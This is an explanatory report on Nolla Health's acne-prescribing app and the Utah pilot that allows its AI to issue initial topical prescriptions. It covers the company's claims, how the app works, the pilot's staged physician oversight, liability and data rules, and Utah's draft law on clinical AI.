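# Nolla Health, its Nolla Derm app and the claim to be the first end-to-end AI doctor

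## The company, acne treatment and the October 2026 claim

Nolla Health is a small New York company that began in Norway in 2024 and treats acne through a phone app, Nolla Derm. Subscribers answer questions about their health and scan their faces with the phone's camera. Software then estimates how severe their acne is and which drug might suit them. On October 5, 2026, the company announced that Utah would let the software issue prescriptions itself in a one-year pilot. The permission covers only adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne, and only drugs applied to the skin, such as creams and gels.

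Luis Wenus, Nolla's co-founder and chief executive, made a much larger claim on X the same day. In the wording carried by the news aggregator Digg, Wenus wrote that Nolla was the first organization in the United States, and possibly the world, with regulatory approval for an AI to issue initial prescriptions, and that this made it the "first ever actual end-to-end AI doctor". An initial prescription is a patient's first prescription of a drug for a condition, as opposed to a renewal, which is a further supply of a drug already prescribed.

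The company made a narrower claim in its blog post, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). It said this was the first pilot in the country in which a state regulator had authorized AI to issue initial prescriptions. In the press release statement quoted in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), Wenus discussed access to care and did not claim to have built a doctor.

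### From Norway to New York

Wenus started the company with Luis Ruben Soenksen and Sean Geiger, according to BeautyMatter's *Nolla Health Skin Health Platform Backed by $4.5 Million Seed Funding* (2025). Soenksen had spent a decade on AI research in dermatology at MIT, Johns Hopkins and Harvard's Wyss Institute. Wenus came from Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, and had led its growth from zero to a million users. Both biographies come from *Seeding the Future with Nolla Health* (2025), an announcement by General Catalyst, the venture capital firm that led Nolla's seed (early-stage) funding round. *Nolla Health*, a page on General Catalyst's jobs board, lists the company as having ten or fewer employees.

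Nolla Health launched its acne app in the United States on September 18, 2025. In one release, Nolla Health (2025) announced that it had raised $4.5 million, opened a headquarters in New York City and begun selling the app in more than 40 states for $59 a month. It has never been a Utah company, although ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) called it one before the network corrected the story.

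The launch release also contained the figure that later coverage repeated most, more than 50,000 patients treated in Norway in six months. That would be nearly 1% of Norway's population. Nolla had two apps there, one that screened for skin cancer and one for acne. General Catalyst, which had just funded Nolla and had reason to present it favorably, credited the acne app with treatment plans for "hundreds of patients". So nearly all of the 50,000 must have come through the cancer app, which means most were screened rather than treated.

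Accounts of that screening's results also differ. Nolla wrote of catching thousands of serious skin conditions, and General Catalyst wrote of thousands of "potentially dangerous lesions". *Nolla Health Gets $4.5M To Bring AI-Powered Dermatology Care Model to US* (Ostertag, 2025) refers to suspicious lesions that the system flagged for follow-up, which is not the same as diagnosing them. The Norwegian figures show that many people were willing to photograph their skin for an app, but they are weak evidence about prescribing for acne, the only use Utah has permitted.

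The American app has changed its name at least once. App Pricing Lab's *Nolla Acne* records its release under that name on Apple's App Store on August 11, 2025. By early April 2026, *Nolla Skin*, a page on the app tracker AppGoblin, listed an app from the same developer with the same release month and slightly more ratings, now for redness and wrinkles as well as acne. It was the only app on the developer's App Store page that month. Nolla Derm is most likely the same app under a third name, but this is an inference from the company having only one product on sale half a year before the pilot.

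It is hard to tell how many people paid for it. AppGoblin estimated about 46,000 active users a month but revenue of less than $10,000, which at $59 each would mean fewer than 170 subscribers. The estimate could easily miss customers who paid outside Apple's system, and App Pricing Lab lists the app as having no in-app purchases.

Before the pilot, humans wrote Nolla's prescriptions. The software scanned the skin and tracked it. A clinician reviewed the treatment plan and prescribed "asynchronously", meaning later and without a live appointment, and Nolla then shipped medication that a pharmacy had mixed to order. An early version of the marketing text, preserved in Appfelstrudel's *Nolla Acne*, offered treatment as if the customer had "a personal doctor" and had a heading about experienced doctors. App Store's *Nolla Acne*, which appears from its number of ratings to be a later version,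 used "clinician" in both places, a wider word that includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both versions included a statement that "our clinicians" did the prescribing.

Yet General Catalyst was already calling Nolla "a vertically integrated AI doctor" in September 2025, a year before the pilot, and promised "clinician-in-the-loop oversight" in the same sentence. The software's authority to issue the prescription was new in October 2026.

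### Acne and the drugs for it

Acne is an inflammatory disease of the hair follicles, mostly on the face, chest and back. Oil and dead skin cells plug a follicle, forming a whitehead or blackhead (a comedone). Bacteria that normally live on the skin multiply behind the plug. The follicle may then swell into a red bump (a papule), fill with pus (a pustule) or form a deep, painful lump (a nodule). Up to 50 million Americans have acne each year, according to Nolla's launch release.

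Doctors grade acne by eye, commonly on a five-point scale from clear to severe. Mild acne consists mainly of comedones with a few papules or pustules. In moderate acne, the inflamed spots are more numerous and cover more of the face. Severe acne involves widespread inflammation or nodules and often leaves scars. The grades are not sharply divided, and two dermatologists can grade the same face differently. This matters because Nolla's software also produces a severity score and uses it to choose among eight approved drugs, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg reporting.

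In its 2024 guideline, the American Academy of Dermatology strongly recommends three classes of topical drug. Retinoids, such as adapalene and tretinoin, are related to vitamin A and change how skin cells shed, so follicles plug less often. They dry and irritate the skin, especially in the first weeks, and doctors generally avoid them in pregnancy. Benzoyl peroxide kills acne bacteria by oxidizing them, and the bacteria have no known resistance to it. Topical antibiotics such as clindamycin act on the same bacteria and reduce inflammation. Because bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, the academy advises against using one alone, and doctors usually pair it with benzoyl peroxide.

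Azelaic acid has a weaker recommendation. It acts mildly on both the plugs and the bacteria, and it fades the dark marks that spots leave, which makes it useful for people with darker skin. Doctors also often choose it in pregnancy.

All of these drugs are familiar, and Americans can buy benzoyl peroxide and low-strength adapalene without a prescription. According to TechSpot, Wenus said that the eight drugs in the pilot cause nothing worse than local irritation or dryness. That is about right for the common effects of topical acne drugs, but it omits more serious risks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, warned in 2014 of rare but serious allergic reactions to over-the-counter benzoyl peroxide products, and the labels of topical clindamycin carry a warning about colitis.

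Oral acne drugs need closer supervision because they act on the whole body. Isotretinoin, a retinoid capsule, is the most effective treatment for severe acne, but it causes serious birth defects. American doctors may prescribe it only through a national safety program that requires pregnancy tests for patients who could become pregnant. They usually also order blood tests to check liver function and fats. Oral antibiotics such as doxycycline encourage bacterial resistance, so doctors try to keep courses short. Spironolactone, which blocks the hormones that drive oil production, can raise potassium in some patients, and combined contraceptive pills carry a small risk of blood clots.

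Utah's pilot leaves all of these to people. Dr. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, told the Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL that any drug that is not topical goes to his own team (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The AI handles only topical drugs, and a wrong choice among them will usually mean some sore skin and a few lost weeks. The riskier errors are failing to recognize that a patient needs more than a cream and mistaking another condition for acne, such as rosacea, which can look much like it.

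### Who may write a prescription

A prescription's legal force comes from the person who issues it. Under federal law, pharmacies may dispense certain drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer them. The states decide who those practitioners are. Physicians qualify in every state. Dentists, nurse practitioners and physician assistants also qualify, within limits that vary by state. Utah's rules are in Title 58 of the state code, which the state's Division of Professional Licensing enforces. A state can hold practitioners accountable by suspending or revoking their licenses, but it can't do this with software, which has no license.

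One way around this would be to change what "practitioner" means. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (Office of Rep. David Schweikert, 2025), a bill in Congress, would allow an AI system to count as a practitioner under federal drug law if a state authorized it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. The bill's existence suggests that the current wording does not plainly include software.

Utah, by contrast, has an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can negotiate a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that relaxes named legal requirements for one company's AI product, for a limited time and on conditions. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told KSL that the state can let a company try out a business model "kind of different from the normal regulations" for a time, and then judge whether it does any good. The contract binds Utah's regulators but doesn't change federal law.

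### What the claim contains

Wenus's claim joins five assertions, and some of them could be true while others fail.

Nolla's claim to be first depends on the word "initial". Nine months earlier, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) had already called another New York startup, Doctronic, the first, and so did a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, Aaron and Robertson's *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (2026). But Doctronic's AI handles only renewals, and the Utah Department of Commerce's summary, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rules out new prescriptions. The distinction matters because a renewal continues a decision that a doctor has made, while a first prescription requires identifying the disease and choosing the treatment. The claim to be first in "possibly the world" is much harder to establish than a first in the United States.

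"End-to-end" has at least two meanings here. General Catalyst used it in 2025 to mean that the service covered everything from diagnosis to follow-up, though clinicians still prescribed at the time. Wenus's "actual" suggests a stronger meaning, that the system treats a patient from start to finish with no human decision in between. In the first of the pilot's three stages, however, two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it.

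The word "AI" in the claim leaves open how much of the work a learned model does. A model could grade the photographs while a fixed set of rules used the grade and the patient's history to select one of eight drugs. Most people would still call that product AI, though they might hesitate to call it a doctor.

Whether an AI counts as a "doctor" depends partly on its range and partly on its legal standing. A physician who could treat only one disease, in adults, with eight topical drugs would be a very narrow specialist. On legal standing, Doctronic advertises itself as "the world's #1 AI Doctor" but says on the same page that it is not a licensed doctor and does not practice medicine. Dr. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania took the opposite view of the company's pilot, saying that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license", whatever anyone called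 it. Sunil repeated the remark in covering Nolla, where it applies more strongly.

"Regulatory approval" is the weakest of the five as Wenus worded it. The trade press used the same verb, as in Bruce's (2026) *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), only relaxes certain rules for Nolla, and under its terms it "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI. It also bars the company from publicity that implies the state's endorsement, with an exception for factual statements. The company's own announcement used "authorized", which is fair. In medicine, "approval" usually suggests that a regulator such as the FDA has examined a product and found it safe and effective. Nolla's founders told General Catalyst in 2025 that they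 would "ensure FDA certifications of systems as they become more autonomous", but an agreement with Utah cannot provide FDA certification.

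## How the app takes a patient from intake to prescription

Nolla says a new patient can go from opening Nolla Derm to having a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. According to the company's blog post, as quoted by ABC News, the patient verifies their identity, gives informed consent, fills in a questionnaire and takes a "quick five-angle face scan", and the software then produces a treatment plan and, "if appropriate", an initial prescription.

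### From sign-up to treatment plan

The identity check matters because only Utah residents aged 18 or over may take part. Acne is most common in teenagers, so many people drawn to the app will be too young to use it. Fadul, the company's medical advisor, told KSL that he hopes to lower the minimum age to 13 if the data support it. Looking at an ID card may not be enough to keep minors out. An adult could sign up and then scan a younger brother's face, unless the software also compared the scan with the photograph on the card.

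Informed consent usually means a patient agrees to a treatment after learning its risks and the alternatives. Here the patient also agrees to let software do part of a clinician's job.

The questionnaire covers basic health information and family history, according to KSL. A patient's answers about pregnancy or a weakened immune system can end the automated process, even if the acne looks mild.

Scanning the face from five angles is better than using one because acne often runs along the jaw and the sides of the cheeks, which barely show from the front. KSL instead described the pictures as photos taken in different lighting. Both descriptions could be right, and lighting does matter, since small plugged pores are easiest to see when light falls across them from the side, and a warm lamp can make skin look redder than it is. A face scan leaves out the chest and back, so the app could learn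 about acne there only from the patient's answers.

The software then analyzes the acne and any excess skin oil and gives an "acne severity score", according to Bloomberg reporting that Sunil relayed. There are two common ways to build such a score. A program can count the spots of each type and convert the counts to a grade, or a model trained on photographs that dermatologists have graded can predict the grade directly. A doctor can check the counts against the picture, but a directly predicted grade is harder to check, and the model will have learned from dermatologists who sometimes disagreed with one another. Nolla has not published which method it uses.

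During the pilot's first stage, the patient doesn't have a usable prescription after the 10 to 15 minutes, because two physicians must still approve it. "Personalized treatment in minutes", Wenus's phrase in the press release, describes the later stages better than the first.

### Delivery and follow-up

Patients can have the medication delivered or pick it up at a local pharmacy, KSL reported. They pay for it separately from the subscription, according to PCWPlus' *Van, ahol már AI diagnosztizálja a beteget és írja fel a gyógyszert*, a Hungarian news article that draws on the company's post and Utah's public register of AI pilots. Nolla must tell the pharmacist that an AI issued the prescription and give the pharmacist a physician to contact.

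The pharmacist has a bigger role than usual once physicians stop reviewing prescriptions in advance, as the last person who can stop a wrong one before the patient uses the drug. A local pharmacist may also know things the patient left off the questionnaire, such as an allergy or a recent prescription for prenatal vitamins, but a mail-order pharmacy that has never served the patient would have no such record. Neither pharmacy will probably see the face scan, because the Utah Department of Commerce's contract with Nolla lets the company share patient data with pharmacies only as needed to fill the prescription.

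Treatment then continues with weekly check-ins, according to KSL. Topical acne drugs usually take two or three months to reach full effect, so the early check-ins are more useful for catching irritation than for judging whether the drug works. The app can also issue refills, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), an article on ASCO AI in Oncology, a news site for cancer specialists.

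Patients who are "not getting the results they want", Fadul told KSL, "get bumped up to one of our clinicians". By that account, the software starts treatment and continues it while it works, and a clinician takes over when it fails. This limits the "end-to-end" claim, because much of a dermatologist's work with acne is changing the plan, such as by adding a second drug, lowering the strength of one that stings, or moving to tablets after three months of creams. The older Nolla Acne app divided the work in a similar way. Its App Store text, which Appfelstrudel preserved, told customers that scans would show when they needed to see their clinician again.

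Patients can also message a licensed physician through the app at any time and at no extra cost, according to the company's post. Fadul told KSL that licensed providers are available by telehealth around the clock. Neither statement specifies a response time, which would matter to a patient whose face has started to swell.

### A fixed list instead of a conversation

Nolla deliberately restricted the software to choosing among preapproved treatment pathways. It cannot write open-ended prescriptions or improvise treatments, according to company material that ASCO AI in Oncology summarized. It bases its choice on facial images and structured clinical data, meaning answers in a set form such as a ticked box, a number or a menu item. PCWPlus contrasted this with ChatGPT, where the user and the software exchange free text. Outside physicians and dermatologists reviewed the program's design before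 the state authorized it, according to the press release.

A general chatbot would handle the same task very differently. It runs on a large language model, which writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time and can in principle name any drug at any dose. A good model would usually suggest something sensible for mild acne, but the way it produces text doesn't guarantee that. Patients can also type anything, and people have found wordings that bypass models' rules. Gizmodo, in an article about Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, mentioned that even poetry had worked and raised the concern that patients with addictions could exploit such a loophole. According to Doctronic's *Prescription refills*, its patients do "complete a quick, secure chat with our AI" to verify their health history before a renewal.

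A fixed list prevents some errors, however poor the model is. The software can't invent a drug, write ten times the correct dose or prescribe isotretinoin, because none of those is on the list. A patient can't persuade it to make an exception, because the prescribing step has no conversation. Physicians can also read the entire list beforehand and build good practice into it. For example, if every plan that contains clindamycin also contains benzoyl peroxide, the software can't break the rule against prescribing the antibiotic alone.

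Fadul defended the program by saying that people are right to worry about "AI in medicine that nobody can control", and that Nolla had built the opposite. He has a good case for the choice of drug, provided that ordinary program code enforces the list. If Nolla has only instructed a language model to stay within the list, the model could still choose a drug outside it, and "cannot" would be too strong.

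The contract also makes the app's limits harder to relax, because Nolla may provide only what its proposal to the state describes, and all the parties must sign any amendment. If the proposal names the drugs, as it presumably does, Nolla can't add another without an amendment.

### The errors that remain

The list limits how bad a prescription can be. It doesn't make the prescription right for the patient.

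The software can misread the image. If it grades severe acne as moderate, the patient may spend months on a cream while scars form. If it mistakes rosacea for acne, the patient may get a retinoid that makes the redness worse. Dermatologists often press on the skin to find out whether a lump goes deep, which software can't do with a photograph. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so a model trained mostly on pale faces could underestimate inflammation in patients with darker skin. Gizmodo cited a Financial Times report that some medical AI tools downplay women's concerns and stereotype some races and ethnicities. Multiple-choice answers leave less room for a tool to react to the way a patient talks, but they don't reduce bias in reading a photograph.

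Patients can also give false answers. Some will misremember or misunderstand the question, and a few will guess which answer would send them to a doctor and lie to avoid it. Lying to a form is easier than lying to a person, who can notice hesitation and ask again. But patients have little reason to lie. Acne creams have almost no value to someone with an addiction, so the abuse that worried Gizmodo is a much smaller problem here than it would be with painkillers.

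Even with a correct image and honest answers, the software can pick the wrong plan, such as a strong retinoid for someone whose skin is already raw. A mistake in a plan itself would be more serious in one respect, because the software would repeat it for every patient matched to that plan. This would be bad for the first patients, but the repetition would also make the mistake easier to spot and correct than a careless doctor's scattered ones.

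The fixed questions can also miss important information. Steroid tablets and lithium can both cause a rash that looks like acne, and the best treatment may then involve the doctor who prescribed them. A patient might tell a dermatologist "this started when I changed my medication," but a fixed questionnaire picks up that clue only if its designers included a question about it. Patients can message a physician, but that helps only if they realize they have something worth mentioning.

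### Who qualifies and who goes to a clinician

To qualify, a patient must live in Utah, be at least 18 and have mild or moderate acne. After that, the software stops handling a case for any of several reasons. Most of them are in the state's register, as PCWPlus reported it, and others come from interviews and press coverage. The middle column below is an inference from how the app collects information.

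| Reason for handing over the case | How the app would probably find out | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Severe acne | Face scan, with the patient's answers | PCWPlus |
| Pregnancy, plans for pregnancy, or breastfeeding | The patient's answers | PCWPlus |
| Weakened immune system | The patient's answers | PCWPlus |
| Need for a drug that is not topical | Assessment or follow-up | KSL |
| Disappointing results | Check-ins | KSL |

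The pregnancy rule exists mainly because of retinoids. It also covers planned pregnancies because acne treatment lasts months, and a patient could become pregnant partway through. A weakened immune system matters because it makes infections of the hair follicles, which can look like acne, more likely and more dangerous.

The system must also hand a case to a doctor if it cannot "confidently select a treatment", according to Responsibility2nd (2026), in *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*, a forum post that copied a summary from the news aggregator Ground News. This sourcing is thin, but the rule is plausible because it is a standard safeguard in medical software.

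Such a rule normally uses a cutoff. The model gives each available plan a score from 0 to 100%, and developers decide how high the best score must be before the software may act on it. If the cutoff were 90%, a patient whose best plan scored 96% would get a prescription, while one whose top two plans scored 50% and 45% would go to a physician. Raising the cutoff prevents more mistakes but sends more patients to doctors, which costs the company money.

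This safeguard can fail because a model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score. If developers trained the model only to grade acne, it would have no category for other diseases. It might then score a photo of rosacea, which can also cause red bumps, as very likely to be "moderate acne". The cutoff only catches cases where no grade scores high, so the model needs a separate ability to recognize other diseases.

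### Two invented patients

Daniel and Anna are invented, and so are the details of their treatment.

Daniel is 26, lives in Provo and has had blackheads on his forehead and a few red bumps on his chin since college. He verifies his identity, consents and answers the questions. He takes no other medication and has no immune problems. The scan gives him a low severity score, nothing in his answers rules him out, and one plan scores well above the cutoff: adapalene gel at night and a benzoyl peroxide wash in the morning. If he is among the first 100 patients, two physicians review the prescription before it is issued. Later in the pilot, the software would issue it directly.

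He picks up the gel the next day. In the second week he reports at his check-in that his skin is dry and flaking, which is normal with adapalene. By the third month most of the bumps have gone, and the app renews the prescription. If they hadn't gone, one of Nolla's clinicians would have taken over.

Anna is 31, lives in Ogden and is ten weeks pregnant. Her acne looks just like Daniel's, and a scan would give her the same score. When she answers yes to the question about pregnancy, the automated process stops, and a clinician takes over and might suggest azelaic acid instead. A simple rule stops everyone who gives that answer, so the software doesn't need to weigh any risks, and the rule is very reliable as long as the answer is true.

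Suppose Anna had signed up seven weeks earlier, before she knew she was pregnant. She would have answered no to the pregnancy question in good faith and been prescribed the same gel as Daniel. A doctor could have made the same mistake, but might also have asked when her last period was or suggested a test before prescribing a retinoid. Whether the app does anything similar depends on how Nolla wrote its questions. The weekly check-ins could limit the harm if they included the pregnancy question each time.

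### What Nolla has and has not disclosed

Most of what is known about how the app works comes from Nolla itself, including the order of the steps, the 10 to 15 minutes, the preapproved pathways and the free messages to physicians. The eligibility rules are better supported because they appear in the state's register. Nolla proposed the contract's safety protocol. The state made it an obligation by signing the contract, but the signature is not evidence that the software performs as Nolla described.

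Very little information is available about the app's models. In an August 2026 press release, Nolla Health described its system only as "proprietary AI technology." The most specific description is in a company profile on the job site Simplify, which refers to Vision Transformers and multimodal models trained on more than a million cases covering over 1,600 skin conditions. A Vision Transformer divides a picture into small squares and learns how they relate to one another. A multimodal model combines different kinds of input, such as a photograph and a medical history.

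The profile describes the earlier $59 service, and no technical paper from the company supports it. If it is accurate and the same models run Nolla Derm, that would be mildly reassuring, since a system trained on 1,600 conditions is more likely to recognize that a rash isn't acne. It would also leave open where the cases came from. Nolla has claimed about 50,000 patients in Norway, at most a twentieth of a million, so nearly all the images would have had to come from elsewhere. Their origin would determine how well the models had learned to read different skin tones.

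Nolla has also not published how it calculates the severity score, how confident the software must be before it prescribes, or whether a learned model or a set of written rules makes the final choice of plan. It does report that clinicians agree with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. The most useful missing number for judging the "end-to-end" claim may be the share of patients whom the app hands to a clinician. The software would be handling nearly all of the routine work by itself if that share were one in twenty, but it would be closer to a sorting system that also prescribes in the easy cases if the share were one in two.

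## What Utah's agreement permits and requires

Nolla's software may prescribe in Utah under a contract the company signed with two state bodies, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors. According to the policy office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot relax a rule alone, and the agency that regulates the activity must also sign before any pilot goes ahead.

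### What the state relaxed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes several forms of regulatory mitigation. The state may exempt a company from a rule, cap the penalties for breaking it, or allow a "cure period" of perhaps 30 days to fix a violation before any penalty applies. It may also grant a safe harbor, which protects a company from state enforcement as long as it keeps to the terms it negotiated. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the legal definition also includes restitution to users, so an agreement can require a company to pay people back.

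Schedule A of the contract sets out Nolla's own regulatory relief. The relaxed rules almost certainly come from Title 58, the state's licensing law, because the division that enforces it signed the contract, and the contract limits no other public body's remedies against Nolla. The ban on practicing medicine without a license is the most likely one. Every other federal, state and local law still applies to the company.

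The permission reveals little about the software because Utah defined artificial intelligence broadly. In the 2024 act behind these agreements, the Utah Legislature defined it as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" influencing its environment. A learned model that grades photographs would qualify, and a simple set of written rules for choosing a cream probably would too.

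The contract runs for 12 months from the day Nolla makes the product available to customers and notifies the office in writing. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), Doctronic's year began when the parties signed, so a slow launch would have shortened its trial but doesn't shorten Nolla's. ASCO AI in Oncology gives the end date as October 5, 2027, which implies a start on the day of the announcement. The office may extend a pilot twice, by 12 months each time, and may end one at any time for any reason. Once the pilot ends, after three years at most, Nolla could keep prescribing this way only if the state had changed the underlying rules.

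To get a signed agreement, the office says, an applicant writes a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more. Outside clinicians and a working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board comment on it, and most applicants revise it several times. The office says it also tries out the product and looks for ways to make it fail.

The standard of proof is looser. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks applicants for "any evidence the product will work as intended" in its list of questions, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. Its examples include FDA clearance, testing before launch and the record of similar products. A company can apparently get an agreement without having run a clinical trial, which makes sense for a program whose main purpose, according to the office, is to gather evidence.

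### The three stages and their gates

The pilot reduces physician review in steps, but two published accounts differ on the details. The ABC News version is probably more exact because it quotes the company's blog post.

| Stage | Nolla's post, as ABC News reported it | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| One | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. First 100 patients, at least four weeks. | One physician approves every prescription. Limited to 100 patients. |
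| Two | The AI issues prescriptions directly. A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks. | The AI issues prescriptions directly. A physician reviews them afterward, daily. 500 patients. |
| Three | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect. | A physician reviews a sample each week. |

Under ASCO's wording, stage one can include at most 100 patients. The company's phrase, "the first 100 patients", could also mean a minimum, in which case two physicians would still approve the prescription for patient 101 if the state had not yet allowed stage two. A minimum fits the rest of the plan better, since reaching a set number of patients isn't enough to move to the next stage. With a strict maximum, Nolla would have to turn new patients away while it waited for permission.

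Whether one or two physicians review each case also matters because the office expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often human reviewers disagree with one another. Two physicians who judge the same case independently provide both rates. If they disagree with each other in one case out of ten but overrule the AI in only one out of twenty, the AI looks rather good. With one reviewer per case, the company couldn't make this comparison because it couldn't measure how often physicians disagree with each other.

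To reach the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. With 100 patients, the 95% target allows five disagreements, and a group that small is unlikely to reveal a rare harm. A company may propose its own benchmarks, but the office and the licensing agency must accept them. The office says that missing a benchmark "stops the advance", however much time has passed. Applicants must also plan how to return to an earlier stage if performance gets worse.

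Nobody has established that 95% is the right number. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, quoted Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, asking whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," Anderson said. 95% is much easier to defend for acne creams than for sepsis, which can kill within hours. But agreement is a weaker measure than accuracy, because a physician looking at the same photographs can make the same mistake as the software.

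The physician team overseeing the pilot includes Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Fadul knows the system well, but an advisor to the company has some reason to want the system to advance. "Independently" in the company's description most likely means that the two physicians don't confer, which is useful but doesn't make them independent of Nolla.

In stage two, a patient could use a wrongly prescribed drug for up to a week before a physician sees the prescription, which is usually a small risk with topical drugs. Stage three is a larger change. If the software issued 300 prescriptions in a month, a physician would check 30 of them, plus the cases in which something had visibly gone wrong. If the software treated a patient's rosacea as acne and the patient simply stopped using the cream, a physician might never find out.

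### Where the pilot stands

In early December 2026, Nolla's pilot must still be in stage one or stage two. Counting from October 5, the four weeks of stage one ended on November 2 at the earliest, and the eight weeks of stage two can't end before December 28.

News coverage doesn't settle which stage the pilot had reached. On launch day, the state's register reportedly still listed it as not started, though the page may not have been updated. Within days, KSL reported that AI was "now prescribing acne treatments for some Utah patients". A month later, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) had a headline that was accurate for any of the three stages, since patients skip the visit even when two physicians check the result.

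Nolla is probably still in stage one. It would have good reason to publicize a move to stage two, and Utah has been slow to reduce supervision before. Tanner reported that Doctronic's pilot was still in its fully supervised first phase in early November, more than a year after its agreement began. If so, no patient has yet received a prescription from Nolla's AI without a doctor approving it first, and Wenus's "end-to-end" system is still a plan.

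The office expects each company to publish a report or announcement every quarter with its current phase and the results that justified any move to a later phase. Nolla's first would be due around early January 2027.

### The doctor behind the prescription

Every prescription in an authorized pilot goes out under the license and national provider number of a human physician, who is the "medical prescriber of record", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. This will apply even in stage three. The office adds that an agreement does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession.

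This is a serious problem for the phrase "AI doctor" if it refers to legal standing. Formally, the software prepares a prescription and a physician is responsible for it, but the physician may first see the case days after the patient has the drug, and in stage three may never see it. The closest familiar arrangement is a standing order, in which a physician signs a general instruction and a pharmacist gives flu shots to people the physician never meets. Unlike Nolla's software, however, the pharmacist is also a licensed professional.

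Under its contract with the Utah Department of Commerce, Nolla can't disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the AI's outputs. Health app companies commonly state in their terms of service that they don't give medical advice, and limit damages to what the customer paid. The liability clause doesn't plainly rule out mandatory arbitration, which would leave Nolla liable but move a patient's claim out of court. Nolla also had to submit its user terms to the office for review before launch.

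Patients physically harmed by the AI's prescriptions can still sue Nolla, as can injured third parties. The State of Utah and its agencies also keep their remedies, except the Division of Professional Licensing, which gives them up only to the extent of the relief in Schedule A. The Division can still act on complaints about a physician's conduct, because the pilot doesn't change physicians' licensing standards.

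The contract preserves these claims specifically for physical harm, while the office promises in its FAQ that patients keep all their usual civil, criminal and malpractice remedies. A patient harmed in another way, such as by a leak of face scans, would have to rely on the contract's general rule that laws it doesn't waive still apply, which should be enough.

Because a right to sue is of little use against a company that can't pay, Utah requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI-initiated risks, or to insure themselves, before the first patient enrolls. Self-insurance would protect Nolla's patients much less, because the money would have to come from the company's own funds, and Nolla is a startup with $4.5 million in announced funding.

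### Patient data and outside auditors

The contract bars Nolla from selling, leasing, licensing or otherwise transferring patients' data to third parties. It makes exceptions for pharmacies, treating providers, the companies that host Nolla's systems, the state and its auditors, anyone the patient names, and legal orders. The clause doesn't stop Nolla from using the scans itself, for instance to train its models.

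Nolla must also label any advertisement it shows to a Utah user in the app and disclose its ties to the seller. The rule is sensible because a patient could easily mistake a paid recommendation of a cleanser for part of the treatment plan.

Every month, Nolla must report to the office on performance, safety and adverse events, and meet with it to discuss the results. The office says it verifies the key figures itself. Outside auditors the office has vetted may also receive patient-level data to validate the results, but only after Nolla removes identifying details.

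That last condition could make audits harder. To check whether the software graded a face correctly, an auditor needs to see the face, but federal privacy rules treat a full-face photograph as identifying. Close-up crops of the cheeks and forehead might solve the problem. Auditors who saw only scores and questionnaire answers could check whether the software had followed its own rules, but not whether it had graded the photograph correctly.

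Utah announced outside evaluators on the same day as Nolla's pilot, according to Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The state had signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). These are large hospital systems with no obvious reason to favor a startup. But the office says it will have third parties vet proposals "moving forward", so the evaluators probably didn't test Nolla's software before launch.

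### Two readings of "regulatory approval"

Two clauses of the contract are relevant to Wenus's phrase "regulatory approval". Section 3(E) disclaims any "endorsement or approval", and section 6(D) sets a rule on publicity, with an exception for factual statements.

On one reading, Wenus's statement is accurate, because two regulators had to agree before the AI could prescribe, and both did. Utah's own officials also call this approval. The office's FAQ has a question about how it vetted Nolla's proposal and a similar one "before approving them", and elsewhere mentions "approved pilots". Journalists used the word too, including Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

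A patient is likely to understand "approval" in the FDA's sense, but Utah gave Nolla no approval of that kind.

Utah approved a trial of the product but, under the contract, not the product itself. Wenus's wording doesn't clearly distinguish the two, although the exception for factual statements is a reasonable defense of it. "Permission to run a pilot" would have been accurate on either reading.

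### The draft law of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, the office posted draft language for a law on clinical AI, which it prepared with state representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 legislative session. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office calls it "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains the draft's terms.

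The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes:

- An assistive system drafts or suggests, and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to.
- A directive system acts before a provider has looked at the case, but keeps to a written protocol approved in advance.
- An integrated autonomous system handles diagnosis, treatment or prescribing "without meaningful review".

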